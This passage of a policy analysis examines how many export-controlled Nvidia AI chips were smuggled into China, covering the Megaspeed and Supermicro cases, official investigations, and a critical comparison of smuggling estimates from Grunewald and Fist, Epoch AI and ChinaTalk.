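Nvidia's statements about its dealings with Megaspeed are also hard to reconcile. It says it banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025. Yet in November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop supplying Megaspeed and was told it did not. The same month, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia, worth about $787 million. These imports are not evidence of smuggling, since the chips may well still be in Malaysia, but they suggest that Nvidia had limited control over who received its newest products.

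The official investigations have not produced an answer either. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The New York Times reported that the department halted the inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Commerce made way for the Justice Department, and both explanations could be true.

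Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. As of 11 November 2026, no one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. Prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia in both the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations but are treating it as a witness, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. The same story, from Reuters, says Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts, rather than deliveries, for export-controlled Nvidia hardware.

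For now, the 50,000 chips are best treated as unexplained. If Nvidia's later statement is true, they were not all smuggled, but concluding that none were would mean relying on inspections that nobody outside the company has been able to check.

### 240,000 chips through linked companies

In November 2026 The Information reported that a group of linked companies had moved 240,000 banned Nvidia chips. If most of them reached China, this network alone would have supplied more chips than Grunewald and Fist estimate were smuggled there in all of 2024.

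The figure of 240,000 chips comes from an investigation by The Information, and no court has tested it. It is unclear how many of them were among the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed imported. Adding the two figures gives at least 376,000, but if The Information counted all of Megaspeed's chips, the total is still 240,000. The 50,000 missing chips may also be in that count already. Chips that moved through a company in Southeast Asia did not necessarily go on to China.

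### The senators' questions

US senators wrote letters in 2026 asking whether Nvidia's statements had misled officials. In a letter dated 1 June, Senator Warren asked Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its board's audit committee what records the committee had seen to support the claim of "no evidence". She also asked whether the committee had reviewed Nvidia's checks on customers after the Supermicro indictment, and whether anyone independent had evaluated them.

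Her letter points to a legal reason to be cautious about Nvidia's statements of what it knows. Many export rules depend on whether the seller knew where the goods were going. Under Commerce Department guidance, a company that sees warning signs, fails to explain them and sells anyway risks being treated as if it had known. Admitting to evidence of diversion could therefore expose Nvidia to penalties if it kept selling to the same customers. This gives Nvidia an interest in denying diversion, though it doesn't make the denials false.

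Huang's own statements about Megaspeed also carry less weight because Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation in November 2026, after his personal tie to a Megaspeed executive was disclosed. He resigned and the board reinstated him 11 days later, but Inside the Suits' *Cooperating with the committee investigating him* (2026) still lists the investigation as open.

### Is smuggling "a recipe for failure"?

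Nvidia has a reasonable technical argument that its newest systems are hard to hide and even harder to run without its help. They are rack-sized machines that weigh more than a tonne, as Huang stressed in May 2025, and they need liquid cooling, specialist installation and regular software updates.

Smugglers can easily get around this by buying eight-chip servers instead, and the Shenzhen workshops do the repairs that Nvidia won't. So Nvidia's claim that it gives smuggled systems no support may well be true without the lack of support deterring many buyers. Buyers would hardly have paid well above American prices for B200 servers in 2025 if the machines were useless. Smuggled data centres are probably more expensive and less reliable than legal ones, but that doesn't mean they fail.

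Nvidia's claim that compliance checks work, at least some of the time, is better supported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the Thailand case, in which three people allegedly tried to buy chips from a Californian hardware company for shipment to China. Gerut reports that in October 2023 they ordered 750 servers, 600 of which allegedly contained restricted chips, for $170 million. One company's compliance controls stopped the deal, and an attempt to order another 500 servers also failed. But these smugglers were fairly careless and discussed their plans in a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", while the Supermicro defendants allegedly had a co-founder inside the company.

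### How big is the bucket?

Whether smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" depends on the comparison. The proven and alleged cases are small relative to Nvidia's revenue, which was about $130 billion in the year to January 2025. The $510 million in Supermicro servers is 0.4% of that, and the full $2.5 billion is less than 2%.

Culper Research, an investment firm that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, puts the Chinese share far higher. Warren's letter cites its claim that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in the year to January 2026. That figure includes sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may have rented their chips to Chinese customers legally, so it is not an estimate of smuggling.

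A better comparison for judging the effect of the export controls is with what a Chinese AI company needs. PC Gamer's figures imply an American price of about $326,000 for a server with eight B200s. If the $510 million all went on such servers, then

$510,000,000 ÷ $326,000 ≈ 1,560 servers, and 1,560 × 8 ≈ 12,500 chips.

The mix of chip models is uncertain because the indictment also covers H100s and H200s. Still, DeepSeek was reportedly developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells, and about three weeks of shipments through one intermediary could have supplied more than enough chips for a project of that size.

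## How many chips were smuggled, according to the published estimates?

The earliest estimates were forecasts. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected only hundreds of controlled chips to reach China in 2023, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. For 2025 they forecast 5,500, with an interval of 150 to 200,000, assuming that Chinese buyers set out to smuggle on a large scale and the US government took no new measures to stop them.

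Later that month, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist summarised and extended this work in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which estimated that thousands to tens of thousands of chips could be smuggled each year. Grunewald and Fist later described the forecast as giving a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

None of the later estimates covers 2023 separately, so "hundreds" is the best figure available for that year. It fits the small quantities that Reuters found in Shenzhen, but the two aren't independent because the CNAS paper cites the Reuters report.

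### The vendor model behind the 140,000 figure

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, more than eleven times the midpoint of their forecast. They took the 2024 press investigations as a sign that the concerted effort had begun, and used them to build a new model. This Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times to get a range of totals.

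The model has two smuggling routes. On the first, shell companies outside China buy small lots of chips and pass them to vendors inside. Grunewald and Fist assume 38 to 150 vendors, roughly half to double the 70 that The Wall Street Journal had found, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. With ranges this wide, a sensible midpoint is the middle on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

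√(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5 vendors

√(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130.4 chips a month, or about 1,565 a year

75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips.

On the second route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. They order directly from chip or server makers, keep some of the chips for show and send the rest to China. The model assumes one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The same kind of midpoint gives

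3.16 × 31,600 × 0.63 ≈ 63,000 chips.

Grunewald and Fist give a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20% chance that they used both, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong. Most runs of the simulation therefore centre on about 118,000 chips and a fifth centre on 180,000 or more, which puts the overall median near 140,000.

The weakest input is the number of chips each vendor sells. Grunewald and Fist drew an average of about 200 a year from the press reports, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of the range in their model. If they had used that average as the midpoint, 75 vendors would have sold only about 15,000 chips.

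They chose the higher range because the reports also describe single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may have escaped notice. Both reasons are fair, but reporters are also more likely to hear about large deals, as the paper acknowledges. The 140,000 figure therefore depends mostly on a judgement about how many chips the biggest sellers handled, and much less on the number of vendors.

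The model could also count some chips twice in runs that add the two routes together, because a cloud front that diverts 20,000 chips may sell them through the same vendors that the first route counts. On the other hand, the low weight on cloud fronts may make the estimate too low. That weight looks doubtful in hindsight, since the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations each concern a single company buying on an enormous scale.

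The 90% interval runs from about 20,000 to 800,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist also warn that they concentrated on ways smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties. They compare the total with the other AI chips China acquired in 2024, mainly Huawei chips and legal H20s. Their median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the new computing power for training AI models (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the new power for running them (1% to 30%). The share for running models is lower presumably because the H20 is much better at running models than at training them.

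### Epoch AI's two measurements

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate counts smuggled chips at two steps rather than adding the routes together. Epoch AI reasons that every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain somewhere outside China and then pass to a buyer inside. Counting at either step should therefore give about the same total, and Epoch AI combines the two results.

| Epoch AI's estimate through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
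|---|---|---|
| From diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From gray-market sales | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The diversion-side estimate starts with a list of 12 alleged cases that total about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro (141,000) and the missing Megaspeed chips (111,000) make up almost 90% of that total.

Epoch AI treats these numbers as upper limits. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers went to China, because the indictment says that most of them did. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) offers some support for this. The servers reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok and would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none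 to all of the 50,000 missing chips went to China.

A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of each range, so it counts three quarters of Supermicro's total and half of Megaspeed's:

0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e.

Epoch AI then makes two more adjustments. It cuts the total by about 20% for false or exaggerated reports, and divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that it thinks has come to light. Its median for that rate is about 25%:

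191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

This is about 15% above Epoch AI's median of 530,000. An exact match would be surprising, since the full model draws every input from a distribution. The short version's result depends heavily on the last step, which scales about 150,000 H100e of discounted allegations up to more than 600,000.

| Detection rate | Half of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China | None did |
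|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 H100e | 1,090,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e | 430,000 H100e |
| 60% | 250,000 H100e | 180,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e | 140,000 H100e |

Because the division scales up every case, removing Megaspeed's 55,500 H100e lowers the total by almost 180,000. If Nvidia did find the chips in other warehouses, the central estimate from this side falls by nearly a third.

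### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI bases its detection rate on those for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can usually find earlier shipments in the company's records. The Supermicro case fits that argument, since the charges cover sales from 2024 and 2025 that nobody stopped at the time.

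That is a reason to prefer a higher rate than for drugs, but it doesn't show that 25% is right. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to see how much evasion their normal checks miss, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI chips. Epoch AI also gives inconsistent ranges, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. The median is almost the same in both, so the central estimate hardly changes, but the low end of the simplified calculation moves from 190,000 to 250,000 H100e.

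Another weakness is using a single detection rate for all cases. Large schemes leave more invoices and involve more people who might talk, so investigators may find a bigger share of them than of small ones. Applying a 25% rate to a list that consists mostly of two huge cases implies that about three times as much smuggling remains hidden as has been found, much of it presumably on a similar scale.

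Later reporting makes that more believable. More than six months after Epoch AI's estimate, The Information reported on the 240,000 chips, which Grunewald describes as going into China as part of shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. These chips could be a large flow that was previously hidden, or some could belong to a flow that was already known, since there may be overlap with Megaspeed.

If a case like this is new, an analyst who had already allowed for hidden cases should add it to the list and raise the detection rate, which might leave the total unchanged. Adding the case but still dividing by the same 25% detection rate would be a mistake, because it would raise the total by several times the size of the case even though finding it means less smuggling remains undetected.

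Epoch AI says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e, which is too confident. The allegations it counts add up to only half that after discounting, and the interval for the diversion-based estimate starts at 180,000. The total could exceed 300,000 only if a good deal of smuggling went undetected. That is likely, but the known cases alone don't establish it.

A random inspection would have avoided the problem. In 2023 CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department keep a register of controlled chips abroad and call in a random selection for checking. Suppose there are 1 million such chips and 10,000 are missing. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 99% chance of being where it should be, so the chance of finding nothing wrong in 229 inspections is

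0.99²²⁹ ≈ 10%.

If inspectors checked 229 chips and found none missing, they could be 90% confident that fewer than 10,000 chips had gone missing overall. CNAS calculated that inspectors would need to check about 460 chips a year to maintain that confidence over every six-month period.

### Does averaging the two sides help?

Estimating smuggling from gray-market sales avoids the need for a detection rate, but Epoch AI's calculation of those sales relies heavily on Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI uses their range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025. It generally assumes that each vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which equals their 17 to 1,000 a month. For the period of the H20 ban, it raises the upper limit on sales per vendor to allow for distributors as large as Gate of the Era.

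It then adds chips that buyers imported without going through the market, on the assumption that vendors and brokers handled about 82% of the total. For 2024, the earlier midpoint becomes

118,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 144,000 chips.

The resemblance to the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips therefore doesn't confirm it, because both estimates depend on the same guess about how much a vendor sells.

The two sides of Epoch AI's estimate also share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases appear in its list of gray-market sales too, although they account for only about 9,000 H100e. The possible overlap between the Supermicro case and the $1 billion in sales reported by the Financial Times matters more.

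Epoch AI combines the two sides by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. Averaging makes extreme totals rarer, because an extreme draw from one side is usually paired with a more moderate draw from the other. The combined interval starts at 290,000 H100e, higher than the low end of either side. This is reasonable if the two sides are independent and their errors cancel out. But because they share reporting and rely on many subjective inputs, they may well be wrong in the same direction, in which case the interval is too narrow.

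A more cautious method would pick one side at random for each draw. The low end of the interval would then fall between 180,000 and 230,000 H100e and the high end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. The median would lie between 530,000 and 700,000, so the central estimate would stay about the same, but the interval would be much wider.

### The estimates side by side

The other cumulative estimate comes from ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, whose article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the smuggled total at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but the year must be 2026, because the calculation accounts for the Supermicro charges from March 2026.

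ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria used the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 and ran his own simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000. The same simulation had given 240,000 before the Supermicro charges. That one indictment raised the estimate by 30%, which suggests the earlier version had not allowed enough for undiscovered cases.

The table shows medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI converted the other two estimates between chips and H100e, and also calculated ChinaTalk's cumulative chip count.

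| Period and unit | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 140,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
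| Both years, chips | No estimate | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| Both years, H100e | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's total contains a unit error. ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, but about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s, which count for much less. Converting the 140,000 chips gives 103,000 H100e, which would lower the total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk's cumulative interval is also too wide for the method, because it adds together the low ends for the two years and does the same with the high ends. The total would reach either limit only if both years were extreme in the same direction.

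Much of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI's chip count for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their computing power is 54% higher, because it assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk's figures imply that roughly 30% were. The Financial Times's reporting on B200 sales during the H20 ban fits Epoch AI's assumption better, at least for those months.

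Epoch AI has no better data on individual vendors than Grunewald and Fist had, and its narrower interval for 2024 is partly the result of a modelling choice. If a simulation draws one average sales figure and applies it to every vendor, a high draw raises sales for all of them, which widens the range. If it draws a separate figure for each vendor, the high and low draws cancel out and the range becomes implausibly narrow. Epoch AI uses a compromise in which vendors share some of the variation.

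Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on vendor counts or a detection rate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, since the importer has little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, but the exporter has to hide where they are going.

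The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 128,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, or about 196,000 at the American price of a B200 server. That is 20% to 30% of Epoch AI's total, from one country alone. Some of the gap could be legal H20 servers, or goods that went through Hong Kong and that Malaysia recorded as exports to Hong Kong. The trade figures make a total of only a few tens of thousands of chips hard to believe, but they aren't enough to choose between 400,000 and 660,000 H100e.

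### Smuggled and rented chips together

In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. By this estimate, smuggled chips alone account for less than that. The estimate also describes the situation almost a year after the end of 2025.

ChinaTalk's breakdown gives an idea of how the two parts compare.

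| Source of China's computing power | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

The two parts add up to 52%, close to Grunewald's figure. Rented chips account for more than two thirds of that total. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's 660,000 raises the smuggled share to 22%.

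The remote-access figure is at least as uncertain as the smuggling one. ChinaTalk estimates 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, including a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, also puts remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026.

Epoch AI says smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power, but its total leaves out rented chips. If ChinaTalk's total also left them out, its smuggled share would be 25%.
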